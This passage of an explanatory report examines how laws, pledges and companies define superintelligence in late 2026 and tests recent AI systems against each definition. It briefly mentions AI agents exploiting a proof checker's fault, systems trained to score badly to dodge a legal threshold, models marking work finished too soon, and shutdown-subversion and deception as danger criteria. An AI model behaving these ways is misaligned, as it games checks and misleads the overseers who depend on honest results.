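| Explosive growth | nearly all industrial work | people at first, then machines that build machines | no |
| Loss of control | planning, deception, recognising tests, computing | computers that people keep running | no |

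## Writing a definition into a law, a pledge or a company's aims

The standard arguments need only a rough definition of superintelligence, because each depends on a few particular abilities. A law that sends people to prison for building a superintelligence needs a more exact one, because a court has to decide whether a given system is illegal. In September 2026, American politicians used the word with very different meanings in a bill and an executive order that came within a week of each other.

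### What Executive Order 14434 means by "Super Intelligence"

President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", on 29 September. It requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where they used to write "artificial intelligence" or "AI", except in statutes. A week earlier, Common Dreams reported, he had told the UN General Assembly that the word "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. Under the order's definition, which Business Today quotes, the new terms cover whatever section 9401(3) of title 15 of the United States Code already calls artificial intelligence, so they don't single out a more capable kind of system.

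That section covers any machine-based system that works towards objectives set by people and can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect a real or virtual environment. Such systems perceive an environment through input from machines and people, build a model of it by automated analysis, and use the model to suggest options or actions.

An email spam filter does all of this. A person gives it the objective of keeping junk out of the inbox. It takes in messages, along with users' clicks on "report spam", and works out how often each word appears in junk and in ordinary mail. Suppose "lottery" appears in 40 of every 1,000 junk messages and 1 of every 1,000 ordinary ones. If half of all mail is junk, a new message with that word has a 40 in 41 chance of being junk, or about 98%. The filter moves it to another folder, which is a decision that influences a virtual environment.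 (A filter that only checks a list of banned words typed in by hand might not qualify, because it hasn't built a model of anything.)

Under this definition, any prediction, recommendation or decision counts as a task, and a system needs to perform only one to qualify. The environment can be physical or virtual. Nobody has to compare the system with people, so the definition doesn't need to specify which humans it must beat or by how much.

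The order has little immediate legal effect. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that it changes no statute, puts no duties on private parties and has no penalties. Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, an alert from another firm, warns that federal wording may drift from that of state laws and international standards, which still refer to AI.

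The order also gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a definition for Congress to enact. He has to assess whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the existing definition of AI, and list the changes other statutes would need. The deadline was 28 November, but by the start of December there seemed to be no published proposal and no public report that he had delivered one. The order doesn't specify whether the public will see the proposal.

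On the day of the deadline, Trump announced on social media that Paul Atkins, head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, would soon make the term mandatory. *Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes the post, which doesn't specify who would have to use the term or what it would mean. If the commission applied the order's meaning to company reports, firms that make spam filters would have to describe them to investors as super intelligence.

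### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban developing or deploying artificial superintelligence. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. A system would be illegal if it met either of two tests, one of capability and one of danger, but the published accounts of these tests differ.

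*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, uses the broadest wording. Their press release, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, is narrower. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI 'Superintelligence'* quotes another statement from Sanders's office. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the text of the bill.

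| Source of wording | Capability test | Danger test |
|---|---|---|
| One-page summary | matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of domains or tasks, or could easily be modified to | can plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government |
| Press release | exceeds humans across most domains | can destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government |
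| Statement in Gizmodo | surpasses human intelligence | can overthrow human governments, or has dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands |
| Bill text, in Stan's account | beats humans in most domains or tasks | can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity |

The bill seems to follow the press release on capability, though it keeps "or tasks" from the summary. The Associated Press report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, published in the Los Angeles Times, also uses "exceeds". But a journalist could easily shorten "match or exceed" to "beats", so these accounts are only moderate evidence that the bill omits "match".

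This difference in wording could decide whether a developer goes to prison. Suppose a system is better than people in 25 of 100 domains, equal to them in 30 and worse in 45. The summary's wording would ban it because it matches or exceeds people in 55 domains, which is surely a broad range, but the press release's wording would allow it because it exceeds them in only 25.

The phrase "domains or tasks" is also ambiguous. If 600 of the 1,000 tasks on a list are programming tasks, a system that is excellent at programming and poor at everything else beats people at most of the tasks but in only one domain. A prosecutor would count tasks to argue that the system meets the definition, and the defence would dispute this by counting domains.

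Neither version specifies whose "human cognitive performance" is the standard. If it is the median adult's, the bill bans what most authors would call AGI, and whether it already bans the strongest systems of late 2026 depends largely on this choice. Both versions omit the "greatly" in Bostrom's definition, so any lead over humans is enough, and under "match" no lead is necessary. From "most" and "a broad range", a judge can work out roughly how to combine the results, but not how to divide work into domains. It is also unclear whether physical work counts. The summary and press release both refer to "human cognitive performance and capabilities", and if "cognitive" describes only "performance", then "capabilities" includes physical ones such as lifting boxes.

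### Banning whatever could overpower humanity

The danger test doesn't require a comparison with humans or ability in many domains. A system that was bad at law and literature would still be illegal if it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. This fits the argument that a few abilities, such as hacking and persuasion, are enough to gain power.

Testers can't let a system try to disempower humanity, so they have to infer from smaller tests whether it could. That also depends on things outside the system, such as how many copies are running and how well people have protected their power stations and laboratories. If a country improved its defences, a banned system could become legal without any change to its software. The word "undermining" in the summary makes the definition much easier to meet, because a program that spread effective lies about an election could be said to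 undermine the government. The press release leaves the word out.

The bill would also pause work on "advanced" systems, which Stan reports are those trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. The pause would start immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems.

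When the bill appeared, it had no number and faced long odds in a Republican Congress. Its sponsors wanted Democrats to make it a priority if they won the November elections. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. But bills lapse when a Congress ends, so unless the current Congress passes it first, Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce it after the new one meets in January. Democratic leaders haven't settled what they will do about AI, and some incoming committee heads oppose even a special panel on it. Trump, who told the UN that he would "only encourage superintelligence", could veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes.

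### A petition, a testing bill and an accord

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of AI, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes the statement in a draft bill to halt the construction of AI data centres.

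The Statement's preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. This is close to Bostrom's wording, but "all humans" could mean each person separately or everyone working together. The ambiguity does little harm in a petition, since people can sign it without agreeing on the exact boundary. A legislature that copied the Statement would have to choose one meaning, and also decide how many scientists make a consensus and how to measure public support.

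The month before, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced a bill that would make developers submit advanced systems to the Department of Energy for testing. The penalty for refusing would be at least $1 million a day, according to BillTrack50. The bill selects systems for testing by their computing power, but it also defines artificial superintelligence as a system that can work autonomously for long periods towards broad objectives, can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks, and may be able to modify itself in ways that could escape human control.

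This definition leaves the comparison group as vague as the Sanders–Casar bill does. The vagueness matters less here because the word affects what the department tells Congress, and no one faces prison if a report uses it too loosely. LegisTrack describes the programme as a source of evidence for Congress, which might consider national intervention if AI develops towards superintelligence.

| Text | Tasks | Humans to beat | Lead | Combining results | Physical work |
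|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14434 | any prediction, recommendation or decision | none | none | one is enough | counts, but isn't necessary |
| Sanders–Casar press release | open: no list of domains | open | any | "most" | unclear |
| Statement on Superintelligence | cognitive | "all", singly or together | "significantly" | "essentially all" | no |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | open: no list of domains | open | none, a match is enough | "most", plus two other conditions | probably not |

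The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed on the same day as the order, avoids the difficulty. It commits the companies to internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. According to Arnold & Porter, these steps apply to every company that trains and deploys "frontier models". A signatory therefore can't avoid them by arguing that its model isn't superintelligent, though it could argue that its model isn't a "frontier" model.

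### Personal, humanist and overwhelming superintelligence

Companies often add an adjective to "superintelligence". In July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta wanted to bring "personal superintelligence" to everyone, meaning an assistant that knows its users well and helps them reach their goals. "Personal" describes whom the system works for. A good human secretary also knows an employer's goals and helps with them, so the description doesn't specify how capable the system must be.

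Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, wrote in November 2025 that his company was working towards "humanist superintelligence". He meant very advanced AI that always serves people, stays within limits and usually concentrates on particular problems. Medicine was one of his main examples. A Microsoft system had correctly diagnosed about 85% of a set of difficult published cases, while experienced doctors managed about 20%, though they worked without colleagues, reference books or AI, which is unusual for doctors. Under Bostrom's rule for systems that excel in one field, a system far ahead of the best doctors could fairly be called a "medical superintelligence", but "humanist" doesn't name a field.

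A company loses little by leaving its aims vague, because nobody can fine it for missing them. But an employee whose bonus depends on "achieving superintelligence" has good reason to ask for a definition.

Some writers on AI risk think "superintelligence" has lost too much of its meaning to be recovered, now that others use it for systems that are merely very good at some coding tasks. They propose "overwhelming superintelligence" for AI that could outthink humanity as a whole. They reason that a clumsy phrase keeps its meaning because nobody wants to use it in casual conversation. Critics reply that whether an AI overwhelms us depends on our defences as well as its intelligence, and that a less intelligent system might also overwhelm us. One critic prefers "takeover-capable AI", which is nearly the Sanders–Casar danger test. Others would rather defend the original word than give it up whenever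 marketers want to use it.

### Testing capability, counting computation or listing dangers

A drafter who wants to regulate superintelligent systems can define them by what they can do in general, how much computing went into them, or which particular dangerous abilities they have.

A capability test measures what "superintelligence" is supposed to mean, and it keeps working when developers find cheaper training methods. But it can only be run on a system that already exists, so on its own it can't prevent anyone from building a superintelligence. Developers can also train a system to do badly at chosen tasks.

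With a computing threshold, developers know before they start training a model whether the law applies to them, and inspectors can check chip and electricity records. If one chip carries out 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 10,000 chips take 29 days to reach 10²⁵ operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above that number, while California's 2025 law on frontier models sets its threshold at 10²⁶.

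A threshold's weakness is that it measures the computation used to train a system rather than the system's abilities. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a developer could match a system trained with 10²⁵ operations two years later using about 1.1 × 10²⁴, far below the threshold. A very large weather model could exceed it. Lowering the threshold every year would cover more of the efficient systems, but also more harmless ones.

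A definition that lists dangerous abilities can cover a specialised system that would fail any test of breadth, such as a system that only designs viruses. Testers can also examine each ability separately. According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the Sanders–Casar bill would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans and modifying their own functions. Stan describes self-modification more mildly, as a warning sign.

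A list of warning signs is hard to turn into a ban, because such lists easily cover too much. A ban on deceiving humans would cover a poker program that bluffs and a chatbot playing the murderer in a party game. A ban on helping weapons designers would have to set a minimum amount of help, because even a chemistry textbook gives them some. Lists also leave out dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

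The three methods work better when used at different stages than as alternatives. Computing power can determine who has to submit a system for testing, as in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. If testing finds a dangerous ability, the developer can be required to remove it or restrict access. The capability test can be reserved for the permanent ban. A separate, lower computing threshold for specialised biological models would catch some dangerous systems that fall below the general one.

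### One clause with all five things settled

The capability test in the press release covers "an AI that exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". That is 12 words. US courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, so its sponsors have a practical reason to be more exact. A version that settles all five things might read:

> "Artificial superintelligence" means an AI system that outperforms human specialists in at least 51 of the 100 cognitive domains in Schedule 1. A system outperforms them in a domain if judges who do not know who produced each entry prefer its work to the best entry from twenty specialists in at least 75 of 100 tasks. The Department shall draw the tasks at random from a list it keeps secret. Each specialist shall have ten years' professional practice and may use any tool except an advanced AI system.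 All domains count equally. No task shall require physical work by a machine or a hired person.

The new clause is about nine times as long, and it still needs a schedule of domains and regulations on how much time and how many copies the system gets. Without the word "advanced", the specialists would have to give up their spam filters, which count as AI under the existing statute. The clause sets no minimum score for the other 49 domains. A minimum helps prevent inflated claims, but in a ban it would create a loophole, because a developer could make a system legal by making it score below the minimum in one domain, such as poetry.

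Applying the clause is expensive. In each of 100 domains, twenty specialists would each complete 100 tasks, for a total of 200,000 pieces of work. At two hours each, that is 400,000 hours, or about 200 working years. At $100 an hour, the department would spend $40 million before it paid any judges. It could reuse the human entries for the next system only if the tasks stayed secret, which is difficult because every system tested has to read them.

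An exact threshold is also easier for a developer to stay just below. The developer could aim for 50 domains and train the system to do badly in the rest. The summary's phrase "can easily be modified" would help close this loophole, but lawyers would argue about what "easily" means.

Luck also affects the result. A system that wins 70% of comparisons in the long run will win at least 75 out of 100 about one time in six. A developer whose system is near the line in several domains couldn't know in advance whether it was illegal. The fairest solution is probably to punish people only if they keep developing or running a system after the department has told them that it qualifies. That makes convictions much easier to defend, but the department can send the notice only after somebody has built the system that the law was supposed to prevent.

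## A worked judgement: the strongest AI systems of late 2026

An official who had to apply one of these laws in December 2026 would start with three systems released the month before. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, Google made Gemini 4 Carbon generally available a day later, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th. They overtook systems only weeks older, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表* (2026) gives scores of 65 for Fable 5.2, 62 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 60 for Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. These scores only compare models with one another, so they don't show whether any of them outperforms people.

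Outside testing takes time, so much of the best evidence concerns earlier versions. A judge can deal with this by taking the best result that any recent system has achieved in each field. This favours the claim of superintelligence, because no single system has all of these strengths. If the combination still falls well short of a definition of superintelligence, the individual systems almost certainly do too.

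### Mathematics

The hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI, has little room left to measure improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 97.6% of the problems and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 87.8%. These results include no human score, so they don't show whether either model outperforms mathematicians.

Open problems are better for this purpose, because whoever solves one has done something that nobody else had managed. For more than ten years, the best result on gaps between primes was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently reduced this to 240, and OpenAI reduced it to 186 with Astra's help. The comparison is with everyone who had published on the question. But OpenAI claims only that Astra "helped", so people with Astra outperformed people without it,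 which doesn't establish that Astra could do so alone.

The best-known claim has the same feature. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. News accounts conflict on what happened. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes a machine-verified proof, and Bauschard (2026), in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, writes more carefully of a "claimed proof". Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* reports that the hypothesis is still unsolved and that an unreleased Claude model only improved a related bound from 41.6% to 67.2%. (The bound is apparently the share of a certain function's zeros known to lie on a particular line. The hypothesis requires all of them to be there, so 67.2% would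 be real progress but not a proof.)

Machine verification would be strong evidence, because a proof checker confirms that every step follows from earlier ones. Other mathematicians would still need to check that the statement given to the checker is the Riemann hypothesis, and that the checker has no fault like the one AI agents exploited at the simulated conference. Until they have, the result should be described as "claimed".

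We can judge whether these systems are superintelligent without knowing whether the proof is correct. A correct proof would mean that Claude and Alpöge together had done better on one problem than every mathematician since 1859. It would be little evidence of ability in other fields, just as Deep Blue's victory was little evidence of ability outside chess. According to VentureBeat, human researchers still choose the problems and supply the initial strategies.

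### Unfamiliar puzzles

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can learn something new. It consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to try things, work out the goal and then reach it. The score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with human testers.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI-3 test, reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day. ARC Prize explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the scores come from different harnesses (the software that connects a model to the test). Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which also preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

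Both figures are valid. The first is better for comparing models under equal conditions, and the second is closer to what a customer gets, since OpenAI uses similar settings in its own products. The score also depends on how much the model reasons. On the Standard harness, Astra scored only 38.6% at medium effort. That run cost $48,090, compared with $26,098 at maximum effort, because a model that reasons less wastes more moves.

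ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games refers to people as a group. In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, nine testers finished every level of one game, but only two finished another. In a forum comment reproduced by qiksolve, ARC creator François Chollet says that about 500 people took part in 90-minute sessions in San Francisco for $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they solved. Many were unemployed or short of work. About ten people saw each game, and the second-best performance became the baseline.

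A typical tester therefore scores far below 100%. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* estimates that testers averaged 48% on the public games. Astra's scores come from a different, partly secret set of games, so the comparison is rough, but 62.7% is probably better than an ordinary person's score, and 99.9% is about equal to that of the second-best of ten testers. R&D World reports that in the maximum-effort run with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of the levels it completed, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This is a clear lead over ordinary adults, but nobody has compared Astra with the world's best puzzle solvers.

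### Work on a computer

OSWorld 2.0 tests whether a system can operate a computer as an office worker would. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on a subset of tasks that work without the internet, taking about 40 minutes per task. That score includes partial credit, which can make a system look much more useful than it is. If every task had four steps and a system always got only the last one wrong, it would score 75% without finishing a single task. OpenAI's table doesn't include a human score or the share of tasks that Astra completed in full.

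Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1. Astra scored almost 17 points lower, but on a different version of the test, so nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from the model.

The Remote Labor Index comes closest to a fair comparison between AI systems and specialists. It uses real freelance projects in architecture, video, audio, data analysis and other fields that paid professionals have already completed. Human judges decide whether a client would find the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 met this standard on 15.8% of the projects, up from 2.5% for the best system when the index began less than a year earlier. Claude Fable 5 had up to 24 hours and a budget of $150 for each project.

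One client wanted a new 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone. Fable 5's version was much better than those of older systems, but the prongs holding the stone were still not up to professional standard. For a bathroom design, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the project file to notice this, which is one reason the Center still uses human judges. When it tried an automated judge, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, although people had accepted only 6.25%.

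Fable 5 is two versions older than Fable 5.2, and the rate has been rising quickly, so the newest systems may do much better. But the rate would have to triple for a system to equal the professional on half the projects, and the professional is one competent freelancer, not the best in the field.

On the Remote Labor Index, the systems did no worse on longer projects. They could finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but failed at jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music. Researchers often measure progress on long jobs by estimating the length of task, in human working time, that a system can reliably finish. This works if tasks that take people longer are also harder for machines, which is roughly true of programming but not of the projects in the index. Anyone who claims that a system can handle "two-day tasks" therefore has to say what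 kind of work they mean.

Reliability is another problem that high scores can hide. Early testers complained that GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper Sol got stuck in unproductive loops and marked work as finished too soon, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026). OpenAI thinks some of these testers missed its last-minute improvements.

### Research and factual recall

In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 judged the model to be "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers". (Mythos is the same model with fewer restrictions, for approved users.) Anthropic had good reason to check closely whether the model could replace its researchers, since that would affect which safeguards it needs. The judgement is the company's own. It has little commercial reason to understate the model's ability, although it might prefer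 to stay below a threshold that brings stricter rules. Anthropic says that tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, were consistent with its judgement.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz disputes how Anthropic applied a related threshold to the November model. He reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR had just estimated that AI was making AI research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly three times as fast. The estimate concerns a different internal model of similar ability. That is a large effect, but it measures people and AI working together, whereas a system that outperformed every researcher would do as well without human help.

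Mowshowitz also quotes Anthropic's tests of how much Mythos 5.2 helps teams with scientific projects, including one on viruses that infect bacteria. Of the 16 participants in that project, 13 thought they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model, and graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overestimating how original a small variation on existing work was. So the model saved the teams a lot of time but was poor at recognising good ideas, which is a large part of a senior scientist's job.

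Factual recall also looks weak. The best score on a test of knowledge and invented answers was Gemini 4 Carbon's, at only 54 on a scale from −100 to +100, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). There is no human score for comparison. Most people would do badly on hard questions from many fields, so a machine can get a mediocre score and still know far more than any person.

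| Field and test | Best result | Compared with | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 97.6%, GPT-6 Astra | no human comparison | OpenAI |
| Mathematics, gaps between primes | 186, previously 240 | all published work, but people helped | OpenAI |
| Puzzles, ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% or 99.9%, GPT-6 Astra | second-best of about ten ordinary adults | ARC Prize |
| Computer use, OSWorld 2.0 | 72.6% with partial credit, GPT-6 Astra | no human comparison | OpenAI |
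| Freelance projects, Remote Labor Index | 15.8%, Fable 5 | one paid professional per project | Center for AI Safety |
| AI research | "well below", Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic's own staff | Anthropic |
| Factual recall | 54, Gemini 4 Carbon | no human comparison | Artificial Analysis |

### The verdicts

The deciding facts differ from one definition to the next.

| Definition | Verdict | Deciding fact |
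|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2014 | not met | no wide lead in many domains; on most freelance projects, Fable 5 didn't equal one professional |
| Genewein and colleagues | not met | a group of experts could send that professional |
| Statement on Superintelligence | not met | some humans are still better at many cognitive tasks |
| Executive Order 14434 | met | the systems make predictions and recommendations |
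| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, capability test | undecidable | the bill names no comparison group and no list of domains |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, danger test | undecidable | no published test shows whether a system could carry out such a plan |

The first verdict assumes that "humans" in Bostrom's definition means people who are good at the work. That is the natural reading, because his next chapter refers to the best current human minds. If "humans" meant typical adults, the verdict would be much closer. Most adults couldn't use the software needed to design a ring, let alone produce a better model of one than Fable 5 does. Settling the question would require giving ordinary adults the same projects, and ARC-AGI-3 is the only test here with a sample of ordinary people.

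A newer system could be much better without changing the verdict. Even if Fable 5.2 did every freelance project as well as the professional, it would only have matched competent freelancers, and Bostrom's definition requires a system to greatly exceed humans.

The DeepMind report sets an even stricter standard, comparing the system with tens of thousands of experts working for ten years. A system that loses to a single freelancer also loses to this group, because the group could have one member do the work alone. The experts are limited to the technology of 2010, but people were already designing rings and editing video on computers then. The same system might well beat the group at proving theorems, but the definition requires it to win at virtually everything.

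Under the Sanders–Casar bill, a prosecutor could argue that Fable 5.2 is better than the median adult in most domains. The defence would compare it with specialists instead and cite the Remote Labor Index. The defence would very probably win under the exact clause in the previous section, which requires a system to beat the best of twenty specialists in 51 of 100 domains.

On the danger test, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, cited by Outlook India, found that existing systems couldn't evade monitoring and resist shutdown well enough for people to lose control of them. That is evidence that those systems don't meet the test, but the report came out before the autumn's models. The bill's list of "precursor" abilities might cause developers more immediate trouble. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or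 biological weapon. If helping to design such weapons is enough for a ban, a court would have to decide whether making a known weapon counts as designing one.

Fable 5.2 can be "Super Intelligence" under the executive order and still be far from superintelligent in Bostrom's sense, because the order's definition doesn't compare the system with people. Every model in the table met that definition before anyone ran a test. A federal agency that buys Fable 5.2 may be right to call it Super Intelligence in a memo, but a salesman who quotes the memo to show that the model outthinks people is substituting Bostrom's definition for the order's.

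### Whether human-level AI has arrived

AGI is a lower bar than superintelligence, and whether current systems meet it is much more closely disputed. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed a press briefing at the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September with "Welcome to the AGI era". Franzen (2026) reports in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that OpenAI said the model probably marked the beginning of AGI, which its Charter defines as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. But OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of professional work, as EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) points out. It did report that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points above the previous model on a new version of that test, but this doesn't show how the model compares with human workers. The disagreement is about which tasks count. Mathematics and puzzles are a small part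 of paid work, and the Charter's definition also covers physical work such as plumbing.

ARC Prize agrees that Astra has effectively reached human parity on ARC-AGI-3, but its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, so a system that falls short on even one skill doesn't qualify. The benchmark's games also have fixed rules and a limited number of possible moves, as R&D World notes, so they can't show how a system would learn a trade that has neither.

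The claim about the Riemann hypothesis shifted the argument to superintelligence. On 22 November Elon Musk wrote that superintelligence had undeniably arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that he didn't name a model or present evidence. But he was replying to a post about the hypothesis, and the day before he had called the proof a feat of superintelligence. He therefore seems to treat one extraordinary result in one field as sufficient evidence.

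LeCun answered that no car can yet drive itself everywhere and in all conditions, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, and that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do. His full reply appears in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). It raises two issues: whether physical work counts, and how quickly a system learns. Physical work doesn't count under Bostrom's definition, so clumsy robots are no objection. The concern with learning speed fits the definition of adaptable intelligence that LeCun co-wrote. One reader replied that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. That is a fair answer to the 20-hour figure, but it doesn't address the point about the billions of hours of driving data that companies already have. Another reader mentioned the driverless taxis that carry passengers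 today. They show that machines can drive well in some places, which LeCun hadn't denied.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in the same week that superintelligence "is arriving". Anews' *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026) reports that he meant systems that could outperform the best humans in virtually every field. He also expects AI to become "clearly superhuman" at improving itself soon. Musk and Wang were reacting to the same announcement, so they probably disagree more about how many other fields a system must also outperform humans in than about what Claude did.

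### Errors that can change a verdict

A system can get full marks on a test without having mastered the field. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have learned about old flaws in training, so it built a second set from flaws that came to light between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on this set, far better than the previous model's 5.5%, but with room for improvement that the first score didn't show.

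Comparing scores from different conditions can exaggerate a lead or reverse it. Many reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, and The Next Web later acknowledged that its own early coverage had done so. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, so Astra's lead under the same conditions was about 55 points, not 92. A new version of a test can also change which model ranks higher. Fable 5.1 led Astra by 65.7 to 61.2 on version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis index, but Astra led by 57 to 49 on version 5, so one model's score on the old version can't be fairly compared with the other's score on the new one.

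A developer's own figures may be accurate, but they aren't independent evidence, so a judge should give more weight to results from testers who have no product to sell. OpenAI chose which tests to put in its table and how to run them. Vellum notes that it also paid for the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. This doesn't mean OpenAI cheated, and its table includes several tests on which Anthropic's models do better, such as Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions.

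In November, OpenAI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks. Astra's average covered 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, because the leaderboard had left out nine on which a substitute model had replaced Fable, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Fable's average was about 59%, based on OpenAI's September figures. Full marks on all nine missing tasks would have raised it to 62%, and zeros would have lowered it to about 55%, so Astra's lead is somewhere between 2.5 and 10 points. OpenAI's claim to be ahead therefore holds, but neither model's score shows how a human professional would have done.
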